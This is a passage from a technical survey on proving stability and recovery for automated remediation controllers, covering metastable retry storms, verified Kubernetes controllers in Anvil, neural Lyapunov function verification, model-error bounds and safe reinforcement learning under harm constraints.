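Each state of the model consists of the number of requests in the queue, which has a maximum, and the number of clients waiting to retry, which does not. At most 9.5 clients per second start waiting to retry. Each waiting client gives up at an average rate of one per 36 seconds (four attempts of nine seconds each). With more than 378 clients waiting, more than 10.5 give up per second, so the number waiting falls by at least one per second on average. Let $V$ be the number of waiting clients and $C$ the set of all states with at most 378 of them. $C$ is finite and the drift condition holds outside it, so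 the chain is positive recurrent.

But $C$ contains outage states, in which the queue is full and hundreds of clients are waiting to retry, so the proof guarantees a quick return only to a set that includes the outage. After that, positive recurrence ensures only that the average time for the queue to empty is finite, and that time could be very long.

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) describes another model of the same failure, in which the system never recovers. A server handles three requests per round, and clients resend up to three per round when more than four are waiting. After a burst of ten requests, the queue settles at seven. It stays there even if no new request ever arrives, because in each round the server completes three requests and clients resend three. The model has no randomness, so a chance run of fast service can't clear the queue.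 To someone waiting for the service to come back, this may look the same as a system that recovers eventually with probability one.

Definitions of metastable failure differ in the same way. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines it in temporal logic, for systems whose parts would each settle alone but can destabilize one another. Such a system has a metastable failure if it can keep leaving its good states forever even though its surroundings behave well. A month of instability followed by permanent recovery doesn't count. Alvaro and colleagues compare time scales instead, so a month in a bad state counts if the system normally settles in minutes. Their definition is closer to what operators mean by an outage, but applying it requires a probabilistic model.

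### Measuring the time to recover

The definition that Alvaro and colleagues use starts from *escape probabilities*. The escape probability from a state $x$ to a set is the chance that the chain, starting at $x$, visits the set before it comes back to $x$. Let $D$ contain two states: Low, with the queue empty and nobody waiting to retry, and High, with both at their maximum. Write $|S|$ for the total number of states. The chain is metastable with respect to $D$ if

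$$|S| \cdot \frac{\text{largest escape probability from one state of } D \text{ to the other}}{\text{smallest escape probability from a state outside } D \text{ to } D} \;\ll\; 1.$$

The chain soon reaches Low or High from any other state, but it rarely crosses between them. A stable queue has only Low as an attractor, and an overloaded one has only High. With the other settings as above, both attractors exist for arrival rates between about 9 and 10.5 per second.

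A computer can calculate recovery time directly by solving a system of linear equations, one per state, for the average times to reach Low from each of the other states. The equations become numerically unreliable near metastable settings, so Alvaro and colleagues also use the eigenvalues of the matrix of transition rates. Apart from their sign, these numbers give the rates at which the influence of the chain's starting state fades. One of them is always zero. If the chain has two metastable states, a second eigenvalue is close to zero, and its size is roughly one divided by the average time to cross from whichever state is easier to leave. A size of 0.0001 per second would mean a crossing time of about 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours. If High is the harder state to leave, recovery takes even longer.

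At 9.5 arrivals per second, the retry queue has a second eigenvalue close to zero. If the operator throttles arrivals to 8 per second after the surge, the eigenvalue moves well away from zero, and in simulation the queue clears quickly. Throttling works because retries add at most 1.7 requests per second. For these calculations, Alvaro and colleagues allow at most 20 clients to wait for a retry, and each retries once every 12 seconds on average. With 8 new arrivals per second, the total stays below 10 and the queue shrinks on average from every state. With 9.5, the total exceeds 10 once seven clients are waiting.

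The choice of 8 therefore relies on the limit of 20 waiting clients. Without that limit, each request could turn into four, and only a rate below 2.5 per second would be sure to clear the queue on average. An operator who wants a guarantee would have to throttle much harder or limit retries.

Spare capacity alone doesn't rule out a slow recovery. In a second example, based on an industrial service, one server passes requests to another and waits for the answers. Requests arrive at 0.5 per second, and the second server can handle 2.8. But the settings allow five retries at the first server and three at the second, so one request can lead to up to 6 × 4 = 24 attempts. The calculated mixing time, which is how long the starting state keeps affecting the model, was $10^7$ seconds, or nearly four months, even though the plot of the second server's behavior looked stable at first glance.

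So a guarantee for a remediation loop should include a recovery time. For the retry queue, it might read: "From any queue length up to 100, with arrivals averaging at most 9.5 per second, the queue falls below 20 within ten minutes with probability at least 99%." This specifies the starting states, the disturbances, the target, the deadline and the acceptable risk. The simulated server missed that deadline. The drift condition can help prove such a statement, as it did for the server without retries, but only if every state in $C$ is acceptable. In that case, $V(x)/\varepsilon$ bounds the average recovery time.

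### Keeping the state out of the trap

Another approach is to keep the queue below the danger point. If the server rejects new requests whenever 60 are already present, the set of states with at most 60 requests is forward invariant. Hardly any accepted request then waits nine seconds, so the retries that sustained the outage never build up. This assumes that rejecting a request takes the server almost no work. Alvaro and colleagues calculated recovery times that support the approach, since they rise sharply only for queues that can grow past about 75.

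Unlike a recovery guarantee, an invariance guarantee applies at every moment, including during the surge. But a server that rejects every request also satisfies it, so it needs a second guarantee about useful work, such as "the server accepts every request when fewer than 60 are present".

Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest changing the order of work instead. In their version of the retry storm, the server keeps original requests and retries in separate queues and serves the originals first. New clients then get answers in time and stop creating retries, so the server can work through the old retries. This avoids turning clients away, but the proof has to cover what happens inside the queue, which a model that tracks only queue length can't represent.

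### Convergence for actions that jump

Queue lengths and capacity shortfalls are natural quantities to use in a Lyapunov function, but a fault such as a missing database configuration file has no obvious numerical size. Temporal logic, which engineers also use to specify discrete-event controllers, requires only a description of the desired state.

In 2024, Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil*, applied it to Kubernetes controllers. These are programs that repeatedly compare the cluster with a written description of what it should contain and correct the differences. Sun and colleagues call their property *eventually stable reconciliation*:

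$$\forall s:\ \Box\big(\,\Box\,\text{desire}(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \Diamond\Box\,\text{match}(s)\,\big).$$

The symbol $\Box$ means "from now on, always" and $\Diamond$ means "now or at some later time". So for every description $s$, if the operators choose $s$ and stop changing it, the cluster eventually matches $s$ and continues to match it. A Lyapunov function has to fall at every step, but this property allows the cluster to move further from $s$ any number of times before it settles there.

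The property excludes one common kind of bug. For example, a controller has to create a network service, then a configuration, then a group of servers, but it crashes after the first step. When it restarts, it finds that the service exists, skips the configuration as well, and never creates it. Sun and colleagues report that, in 16 popular controllers, earlier testing tools had found 70 bugs that kept the cluster from ever reaching the desired state, or 69% of all the bugs those tools detected.

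Anvil is a framework for writing controllers in the Rust programming language, with proofs that a computer checks. Sun and colleagues used it to build and verify controllers for ZooKeeper (which coordinates distributed programs), RabbitMQ (which passes messages between programs) and FluentBit (which collects logs). The proofs cover the executable code as well as an abstract design. The first convergence proof took about two person-months and the other two about two person-weeks each. Together, the controllers have 3,940 lines of executable code and 23,975 lines of proof.

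The work exposed faults that tests had missed. The first version of the ZooKeeper controller could get stuck permanently if it crashed while changing the number of servers, and a widely used controller had a similar bug that extensive fault-injection tests had not found. The RabbitMQ controller could give two clusters' network services the same name, and it would then switch one shared object back and forth forever between the two clusters' descriptions. Sun and colleagues noticed this because the oscillation prevented them from completing the proof.

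They also proved an invariance property for RabbitMQ, that the controller never reduces the number of servers in a cluster, because doing so could lose data. They first relied on a rule that rejected any change to a description that lowered the number. While working on the proof, they found a way around this rule. If someone deleted a description and wrote a new one with fewer servers, the controller could find the old, larger group before Kubernetes had removed it, and shrink it.

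After verification, 854 tests with injected crashes found no bugs, and 993 functional tests found one. Sun and colleagues had written a model of ZooKeeper's interface and trusted it without proof. The model left out a misconfiguration in which ZooKeeper runs but rejects all writes, and the controller got stuck in that case. They corrected the model, the code and the proof.

### What eventual convergence assumes

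A proof that something eventually happens has to assume that other things eventually happen too. Anvil's proofs assume *weak fairness*, which means that if an action remains possible, such as the network delivering a message, it eventually occurs. They also assume that crashes and failed requests eventually stop, though any number may occur before then.

Faults in a large cluster never stop for good, but assuming that they do is less drastic than it sounds. Sun and colleagues discuss a similar assumption, that the desired state stops changing. They point out that a controller cannot know whether another change is coming, so it has to converge whenever the desired state stays the same for long enough. By the same reasoning, it has to converge whenever faults pause for long enough, but the theorem doesn't specify how long that is. If convergence takes ten minutes without faults and something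 breaks every five, the cluster may never reach its desired state, even though the theorem holds. ISS handles continual faults better because it bounds the deviation while disturbances continue.

*KUBEDIRECT* (2026), which describes a faster cluster manager for short-lived cloud programs, makes a more realistic assumption. It assumes that its chain of controllers is fully connected infinitely often, each time for long enough to pass messages from one end to the other. Faults can then recur forever, provided there are gaps between them, and the gaps can be short because messages take milliseconds.

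The assumptions about other software are harder to defend. Anvil includes models of several controllers built into Kubernetes. One of them can keep updating the same object as the verified controller and win the race every time, so the proofs assume that it eventually pauses until the verified controller has made its change. Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2026) object that this excludes metastable failures, which occur when such interference persists. The objection is sound, but it concerns the theorem's scope, not its correctness. Sun and colleagues say that Anvil cannot rule out conflicts with custom controllers it does not model. Such problems are fairly common. *Garen* (2026) analyzed 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers and found many still unresolved. Developers often rejected proposed fixes because the fixes would break compatibility or slow the system down.

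All three Anvil controllers are hand-written programs that list every step, and the proofs go through those steps one at a time. This method doesn't carry over to a neural network, which has no such list. Adding a deadline to the property would not be a small change either. Sun and colleagues measured average run times of 195 to 439 milliseconds for one pass of their controllers, less than 1% of the time the whole system took to reach its desired state. Most of the remaining time was spent on work outside the controller, such as restarting containers (the packages in which Kubernetes runs software), so a proof of recovery within ten minutes would also need bounds on how long those restarts take.

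## Finding and checking a Lyapunov function for a learned controller

Lyapunov's condition applies to a neural network even though the network has no list of steps for a proof to follow. If $f(x)$ is the state that follows $x$ in the closed loop, the proof requires a Lyapunov function $V$ with $V(f(x)) < V(x)$ at every state $x$ in a region around the target, except the target itself. People can rarely guess such a $V$ for a neural controller, so they usually train one, often as a second neural network, and then use software to prove the inequality throughout the region, including at states that training never visited.

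### Propose, search, retrain

Most methods repeat the same few steps:

1. Propose a candidate $V$, and often a controller along with it.
2. Search for a *counterexample*, meaning a state at which $V$ fails to fall.
3. Add any counterexamples to the training data, retrain, and search again.
4. Once the search finds nothing, run a verifier that covers every state in the region. If it returns a counterexample, go back to step 3. If it proves that there are none, stop.

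The shop's capacity shortfall $x$ gives an example small enough to work by hand. Suppose a trained policy orders half of any shortfall but removes 2.4 times any surplus. A network with two neurons can express this rule:

$$u = 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x(k+1) = x(k) - u(k),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$ is a common building block of neural networks. A shortfall of 100 becomes 50, and a surplus of 100 becomes a shortfall of 140.

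Suppose the candidate is another two-neuron network, $V(x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with $a = b = 1$ initially. At $x = -100$, $V$ rises from 100 to 140, so this state is a counterexample. Retraining penalizes the rise, which increases $b$ relative to $a$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 1.3$, $V$ still rises at this state, from 130 to 140. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, it falls from 200 to 140. It also falls at every other nonzero state, by 0.5 times any shortfall and 0.6 times any surplus.

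The policy never changed. The loop was stable from the start (a surplus of 100 leads to shortfalls of 140, 70 and 35), and only the first $V$ was wrong. A failed search for a Lyapunov function is therefore weak evidence that a loop is unstable. In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022), Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues prove that if an equilibrium is asymptotically stable, some neural network meets the Lyapunov conditions on almost all of its region of attraction, though training may not find that network.

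The search in step 2 can be quick and unreliable. A common method starts from many random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this helps. With this search, the method learned a controller for an inverted pendulum in about 8 seconds and succeeded in every run. When all the counterexamples came from the verifier instead, it took over 300 seconds and succeeded in 80% of runs. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) runs the verifier only after training.

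### Covering every state

A verifier has to be *sound*, meaning it never accepts a false inequality, but it may fail to reach an answer. Three kinds of verifier are common.

*Satisfiability (SMT) solvers* take a logical formula and look for values that make it true. Here the formula states that $x$ is in the region and $V$ does not fall. If the solver proves that no values satisfy the formula, the inequality holds throughout the region. The solver dReal can handle functions such as sines because it works with a small tolerance. Its "unsatisfiable" answers are reliable, but its other answer, "δ-sat", may mean only that the inequality comes close to failing.

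*Mixed-integer programming* uses the fact that each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. With one yes-or-no variable per neuron, the network becomes a set of linear constraints. Forty neurons have about a trillion on-off patterns, though a good solver can rule out most of them in groups. The plant has to be linear as well, so Wu and colleagues bound its equations above and below with linear functions on small boxes of states. They split a box if it produces a counterexample that doesn't hold under the real equations.

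*Bound propagation* pushes a whole box of states through the network at once and calculates limits on the output. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the box and tries again, a procedure called branch and bound. Here is how it would check the shop's $V$ for surpluses between 50 and 100, using the simplest kind of limits:

| Surplus | $V$ now is at least | $V$ next is at most | Guaranteed fall |
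|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | 100 | 140 | −40: split |
| 75 to 100 | 150 | 140 | 10 |
| 50 to 75 | 100 | 105 | −5: split |
| 62.5 to 75 | 125 | 105 | 20 |
| 50 to 62.5 | 100 | 87.5 | 12.5 |

The first row fails because it combines the smallest current value with the largest next value, though no single surplus produces both. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Yang and colleagues use, keeps linear expressions in $x$ instead of only numeric limits. In this example it would find that the fall is 0.6 times the surplus, and so at least 30, without splitting anything. It also checks many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor.

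Yang and colleagues ran this method on controllers that Wu and colleagues had trained. It was slower than mixed-integer programming on the pendulum (11.3 seconds against 7.8) but faster on harder systems. It took 129 seconds against 448 for a cart balancing a pole, and 217 against 1,935 for a simple drone model.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, tighten the limits further. Their networks have a built-in cap on how fast the output can change, from which they derive caps on how sharply it can curve. The value and slope at the center of a box, together with a cap on curvature, limit $V$ over the whole box. The error shrinks with the square of the box's width, so the verifier needs fewer boxes. Their verifier took 0.7 seconds to check that $V$ falls for the pendulum. dReal took about 16 minutes in two runs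 and timed out at one hour in two others. α,β-CROWN took 4.4 seconds, but stopped with numerical or internal errors on the other five systems.

### The trouble near the target

Close to the target, both $V$ and its decrease approach zero, so even small errors in the limits matter. Consider a box of surpluses between 0 and some small $h$. Under the simple limits, $V$ is at least 0 now and at most $1.4h$ at the next step. The guaranteed fall is therefore $-1.4h$, which is negative however small $h$ is, so no amount of splitting can prove that $V$ decreases. Linear expressions help if a box ends exactly at the target, and Yang and colleagues adjusted their verifier to favor splitting at that point.

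Many other methods leave a small ball around the target unchecked. Wu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case. If $V$ falls by at least $\zeta$ at every step outside the ball, the state enters the ball within about $V(x(0))/\zeta$ steps. It then stays in a somewhat larger set around the target, if this set fits inside the verified region.

This may matter little for a remediation loop, because an operator seldom cares whether the shop settles exactly on its target or within two servers of it. The result also bounds the time needed to reach the ball, whereas asymptotic stability gives no such bound. If $V$ starts at 200 and falls by at least 5 per step, a loop that runs every 15 seconds reaches the ball within ten minutes.

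Wei and colleagues exclude balls with radii from 0.05 to 0.5, and the region where the state eventually stays can extend beyond the ball. Their algorithm also reports success if its upper and lower estimates of the worst case differ by less than a tolerance of one millionth. In their three largest systems, the decrease they require near the ball is smaller than this tolerance, so if a run ended by this rule, $V$ might not be falling everywhere outside the ball. A run that ends with a lower estimate of zero or more doesn't have this problem.

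### Finding a large region

Older methods proved that $V$ decreases throughout a box, then certified only the largest sublevel set of $V$ that fits inside. Yang and colleagues show how much of the region of attraction this can miss. Suppose the state is two numbers that each shrink by 10% per step, the box is the square from −1 to 1 in both, and $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$. The older method certifies the disc of radius 1, which covers 79% of the square. But no state that starts in the square ever leaves it, so the whole square belongs to the region of attraction.

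The newer condition requires one of two things at each state $x$ in the box. Either $V(x) \ge \rho$, which puts the state outside the certified region, or $V$ falls by at least a fixed percentage and the next state is still in the box. The certified region is every state in the box with $V(x) < \rho$. This condition makes training easier because $V$ no longer has to fall at states from which the controller cannot recover. For a six-variable drone model, the search always found counterexamples to the older condition, so training could never finish.

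The same geometry makes it hard to choose training samples. A ball that touches every side of its box fills 79% of the box in two dimensions but only 1.6% in eight. In twenty dimensions, about one random sample in 40 million would land inside it. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) addresses this with a theorem by Vladimir Zubov, who described a Lyapunov function that rises from 0 at the target to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. A network trained to approximate this function estimates where the edge is as training proceeds. The method moves its samples by gradient steps instead of drawing them at random, and enlarges the training box as the region grows. This first stage produces a mostly working controller and a rough $V$ for further refinement.

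### What the benchmarks cover

The table gives verification times for controllers that each group trained itself. For Wei and colleagues, the time listed is for the check that $V$ decreases, which takes most of the verification time on the larger systems.

| Simulated system | Variables | Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Wei and colleagues, 2026 | Share of box certified, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 0.7 s | 72% |
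| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s | 1.9 s | 62% |
| Third-order test equations | 3 | – | 1.3 s | 40% |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 94 s | – | – |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | – | 13 s | 5% |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 h | 8.4 min | – |
| Drone holding its height by laser sensor | 8 | 8.9 h | – | – |
| Robot arm with four joints | 8 | – | 9.5 h | – |

The two columns of times are not directly comparable. For the six-variable drone, Yang and colleagues used a box with roughly 1,900 times the volume of the one in the 2026 work, but the 2026 work allows for a slight wind.

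Learned functions certify a much larger region than the classical method, which approximates the system with linear equations near the target. On the pendulum, the learned function certifies 72% of the box and the classical method 23%. On the cart, the figures are 5% and 0.2%, so even the learned function leaves most of the box uncertified, and the box itself only allows the pole to lean about 23 degrees.

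The drone with a laser sensor is the example most like a remediation loop, because its controller doesn't receive the whole state. A second network, called an observer, estimates the state from six distance readings. The certificate must also cover the estimation errors, which doubles the number of variables from four to eight. Yang and colleagues verified it for heights within 10 centimeters of the target and assumed no disturbances after the start.

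### Language models that propose and Lean proofs that check

A candidate can also come from a language model rather than from gradient training. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, October 2026), a language model writes $V$ as a formula, together with a formula for the controller if the system has one. The software breaks the claim into separate inequalities and sends each to an SMT solver or to Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small core program checks every step. If a solver finds a counterexample, the software sends it back to the model, which tries again, up to five times. If the solver times out or returns "δ-sat", a second agent tries to write a Lean proof and repairs it using the error messages.

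One of their examples shows what each tool is good at. The task was to keep a two-variable system out of an unsafe disc. The model proposed a controller and the function $W = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which is positive inside a circle of radius 1. If $W$ increases everywhere on the circle, the state can't get out. Solvers proved three of the four inequalities within the 30-second limit. The last one was that

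$$\sum_{i=1}^{2} \frac{2x_i^2}{1+x_i^2} \;+\; \frac{x_1^2 - 7}{5}\,x_1x_2 \;+\; \frac{2\,(1+\cos x_1)}{5}\,x_2^2 \;>\; 0 \quad\text{everywhere on the circle.}$$

Two of the solvers cannot handle cosines, dReal needs bounds on the variables, which this problem does not have, and the fourth solver timed out. The Lean proof, which succeeded on the third attempt, takes a few lines of algebra. On the circle, the sum over $i$ is at least 1, the middle term is at least −0.7, and the last term is never negative, so the total is at least 0.3.

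Cao and colleagues' full system solved 81 of the 105 stability and safety problems in their benchmark, 63 of them without feedback. It solved 57 with only solvers and 60 with only Lean. They also rechecked results from five earlier tools without the usual shortcuts, such as skipping the area around the target. The earlier tools had accepted certificates for 19 of the 51 systems that at least one of them could handle, and 11 of the 19 passed the recheck. Four of the other eight ended in "δ-sat", so they are unproved but not necessarily wrong.

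These certificates apply to controllers that the language model writes as short formulas. An operator who already has a trained network in production would need one of the network verifiers described above.

*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, July 2026) presents a library of general theorems that such proofs can build on, including a version of Lyapunov's theorem with few assumptions. $V$ must be continuous, zero exactly on the target and positive elsewhere, and must never rise during a run. For some $c > 0$, the states with $V(x) \le c$ must also form a compact set (closed and bounded, in ordinary space). The target may be a set of states, such as "between six and eight servers". The loop itself need not be continuous, so the theorem also covers autoscalers that round and plants that switch between modes. The theorem proves stability but not convergence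 to the target.

The library cannot yet fully prove that an equilibrium is stable for loops described by differential equations, because Lean's main mathematics library lacks a theorem that solutions exist for all time. Loops that update in discrete steps avoid this problem, since the next state always exists.

Doll and Shames stress that Lean checks theorems but not definitions. An error by Wu and colleagues illustrates the difference. They reported a provably stable controller for a six-variable drone model. The verifier was supposed to skip only a small cube around the target, where all six variables are below 0.1 in size. Yang and colleagues found that the code skipped every state in which *any* variable was below 0.1. These states make up 47% of the box by volume and include every state in which the drone is tilted but otherwise on target. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code,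 training on this system no longer succeeded.

A complete Lean proof would have exposed this mistake, because the stability theorem requires $V$ to fall at the skipped states too. But if someone had entered the wrong mass for the drone, Lean would have accepted a valid proof about a drone with that mass rather than the real one. Modeling errors like this are the bigger worry for a cloud service, because its equations are already estimates.

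### From the model to the real plant

A certificate for a model can still cover the real plant if the two are close enough. Let $\hat f$ be the model, and suppose that the real next state $f(x)$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from the predicted one. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $V$, which is the most that $V$ can change per unit of distance. Then

$$V(f(x)) - V(x) \;\le\; V(\hat f(x)) - V(x) + L\varepsilon.$$

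If the verifier proves that $V$ falls by at least $m$ on the model, then $V$ falls by at least $m - L\varepsilon$ on the plant. The certificate therefore holds for the plant wherever $m > L\varepsilon$, as long as the real state stays in the verified region. For example, if $L = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, then $L\varepsilon = 0.2$. A verified decrease of 0.3 guarantees a decrease of at least 0.1 on the plant, but 0.15 is too small to guarantee any. Multiplying $V$ by ten doesn't help, because it multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by ten.

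The decrease in $V$ shrinks near the target, so a constant model error always exceeds it close enough to the target. The shop's loop corrects 80% of the shortfall, so with $V = |x|$ and $L = 1$, $V$ falls by $0.8|x|$ on the model. If the model can be wrong by 5 units, $V$ is certain to fall only while the shortfall is above 6.25 units. The shortfall then settles somewhere within 6.25 units of zero.

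An error that shrinks along with the shortfall is less harmful. If each new server does $\Delta$ times the expected work, the model is off by $0.8\,|\Delta - 1|\,|x|$, and the test passes for $\Delta$ between 0 and 2. The loop is stable up to 2.5, but the test is stricter because it is based on the error always pushing in the worst direction.

Zhou and colleagues apply this idea to plants whose equations nobody has written down. They train one network to imitate the plant and another to serve as $V$. To limit the imitation error, they start with the largest error at any sampled point and add an allowance for the gaps between samples. For a vehicle following a path, the largest sampled error was 0.007. No point was supposed to be further than 0.0001 from a sample, and the Lipschitz constants of the plant and its imitation were at most 45 and 108. The total is

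$$0.007 + (45 + 108) \times 0.0001 = 0.0223.$$

Multiplying this by 4.43, the steepest slope of $V$, gives 0.099. This is about 1% below the verified rate of decrease, 0.1, so the certificate transfers.

The gap of 0.0001 is hard to meet because the samples have to cover two state variables and one input. Filling even a cube with sides of length 1 that densely takes hundreds of billions of points. The method also requires a known Lipschitz constant for the real plant, to rule out sudden changes between samples. Many services do change suddenly, for instance when waiting times get long enough that clients give up and retry.

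$\varepsilon$ also cannot be an average. A traffic model may predict the next minute very well on ordinary days and badly during a surge, and the inequality has to hold during the surge. Wei and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which treats model error as a disturbance of limited size. They write that the resulting guarantee is "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself", and they leave finding that bound to others.

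### Why size and discreteness are hard

None of these neural-network methods has verified a system with more than eight variables. Progress beyond that is slow because the number of boxes in branch and bound can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Cutting each variable's range into ten parts produces 100 boxes for two variables, 100 million for eight, and $10^{20}$ for twenty. Better limits reduce the number of parts needed, but Wei and colleagues' worst-case formula is still exponential in the number of variables. Their times rose 38-fold from the four-variable cart to the six-variable drone, and 68-fold from the drone to the eight-variable arm. Any projection is crude because these are different machines, but if times rose another 68-fold for every two variables added, ten variables would take about a month and twelve about five years.

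Infrastructure problems quickly come to need many variables. With a delay of ten steps, the shop's single shortfall needs eleven, because the state must include everything on order. If the whole loop is linear, standard matrix calculations find a $V$ even for hundreds of variables. With a neural controller, eleven variables is already more than the largest example in the table has.

The verified networks are also small. The 2024 drone controller has two layers of eight neurons, and the robot arm controller has 32 neurons in its hidden layer, while a language model can have billions of weights.

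Formulas can work for systems with more dimensions when those systems have a convenient structure. Cao and colleagues built 14 new high-dimensional problems for their benchmark and solved eight of them.

Discrete states cause a different problem. Yang and colleagues assume the plant is continuous, Wu and colleagues also need a Lipschitz constant, and Wei and colleagues require twice-differentiable equations. A rule that rounds up to a whole number of servers violates all three assumptions. The search for counterexamples also follows gradients, which don't exist for a discrete choice such as whether to restart a database.

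If a system has few enough states, a program can check them all. A queue of at most 100 requests with at most 20 clients waiting to retry has 101 × 21 = 2,121 states. The program can run any policy, including a neural network, in each state and calculate whether $V$ falls on average. But 50 services that may each be running, failed or restarting have $3^{50}$ combinations, about $7 \times 10^{23}$. That is too many to check one by one, and the states have no smooth structure that a verifier could use instead.

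A team could instead describe a cluster by a few totals, such as queue length, working capacity and capacity on order, and verify a small network on that model. Any detail the totals omit then counts as model error. If $L = 4$ and the verified decrease is 0.2, these omissions must together shift the next state by less than 0.05.

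## Training a controller under safety and stability constraints

Training that ignores stability may keep producing controllers that a verifier rejects but can't repair. *Safe reinforcement learning* builds the stability requirement into training. Some methods constrain only the final policy, which is enough if the loop learns in a simulator. If the loop keeps learning in production, the policies it tries along the way must be constrained too.

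### Limits on expected harm

The usual formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). The system moves randomly between states, with probabilities that depend on the current state $x$ and the action $u$. Each step has a cost $c(x,u)$, such as the price of the servers, and a harm $h(x)$, such as 1 for every minute of overload. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c\big(x(k),u(k)\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k h\big(x(k)\big)\Big] \le b.$$

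Suppose the shop's operators set $b$ to 5 overload minutes a month. A policy that causes exactly 5 minutes every month meets this limit. So does a policy that causes none in 99% of months and a 500-minute outage in the other 1%, because its average is also 5. Under this constraint, the two policies count as equally safe. The constraint does limit bad months a little, because the average would exceed 5 if more than 1% of months had 500 or more overload minutes. But if months are independent, a policy at that limit has about a 70% chance of at least one such outage in ten years.

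The operators could instead count only hour-long outages as harm. If $h$ is 1 the first time in a month that an outage reaches its sixtieth minute, and 0 otherwise, then the expected monthly total is the probability that the month has an hour-long outage, and $b = 0.001$ limits that probability to one in a thousand. The state then has to include how long the current outage has lasted. Checking the limit also takes far more data, since a policy at the limit produces only about ten months with an hour-long outage in 10,000 simulated months.

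The standard way to solve a CMDP is the *Lagrangian method*. It replaces the constraint with a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on harm and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c\Big] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k h\Big] - b\Big).$$

The price $\lambda$ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. Suppose the shop can choose between a lean policy that costs \$100 a month and causes 20 overload minutes on average, and a careful one that costs \$160 and causes 2. With a limit of $b = 5$ minutes, they score $100 + 15\lambda$ and $160 - 3\lambda$, so the lean policy has the lower, better score when $\lambda$ is below 3.33, and the careful one does above that. Each lean month raises $\lambda$ five times as much as a careful month lowers it, so the method settles into about one lean month for every five careful ones. This mix averages exactly 5 overload minutes a month in the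 long run and is the cheapest way to meet the limit, but every lean month still has an expected 20.

In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) object to the method because it is safe only in the limit and guarantees little about the policies used during training. They add that alternating between updates to the policy and the Lagrange multiplier tends to cause numerical trouble.

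### Policy updates that stay within the limit

Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that already meets the limit and allow only updates that preserve this. They use a function $L \ge 0$ that acts as a budget for the harm still to come. It has to satisfy $L(x(0)) \le b$ and, at every state before the end of the run,

$$h(x) + \mathbb{E}\big[L(x(k+1)) \,\big|\, x(k) = x\big] \;\le\; L(x).$$

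Each step's harm comes out of the budget, and on average the next state's budget is no larger than what remains. Summing this inequality over a run shows that the expected total harm is at most $L(x(0))$, and so at most $b$. As with an ordinary Lyapunov function, a condition on single steps proves something about the whole run. But Chow and colleagues' "Lyapunov function" shows only that the expected harm stays within the limit, not that the system returns to a target.

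Suppose the shop's baseline policy causes an average of 2 overload minutes a month and the limit is 5, which leaves a margin of 3 minutes. If the loop makes one decision per minute, a 30-day month has 43,200 decisions, and splitting the margin evenly gives each decision an allowance of about 0.00007 minutes. A new policy may choose a cheaper action than the baseline would if this raises the expected future harm by no more than the allowance, assuming the baseline takes over again at the next step. Even if the new policy uses every allowance, the expected total is 2 + 3 = 5 minutes. The new policy then becomes the baseline, and the procedure repeats. Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in the sequence meets the limit and costs no more than the one before it.

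The proof assumes the algorithm knows the system's transition probabilities exactly. For systems too large for that, Chow and colleagues train neural networks to estimate future cost and harm, so safety depends on the accuracy of those estimates. This is a serious weakness for remediation because the training data contain few long outages, which are rare, and the estimate of expected harm is likely to be least accurate for the actions that lead to one.

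Both versions were tested on a simulated robot crossing a 25-by-25 grid. The robot had to reach its destination quickly while driving over no more than five obstacles on average, and 5% of its moves went in a random direction. With known probabilities, policy iteration met the limit at every obstacle density tested. The Lagrangian method found nearly optimal routes in most settings but began to break the limit as obstacles became denser. The learned versions started from a random policy to make the task harder. Once training found a safe policy, every later policy stayed within the limit. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extends the idea to actions on a continuous scale.

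Even with exact probabilities, the method's guarantee covers only the average, so it still permits the 500-minute outage. It improves on the Lagrangian method by applying the same limit to every policy the loop uses during training.

### Learning inside a certified region

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) aims for stability in the ordinary control-theoretic sense. Its algorithm experiments only at states from which the loop is almost certain to recover, and uses the results to enlarge that set of states and improve the controller. An earlier paper, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016), used the same approach to enlarge the set for a fixed controller.

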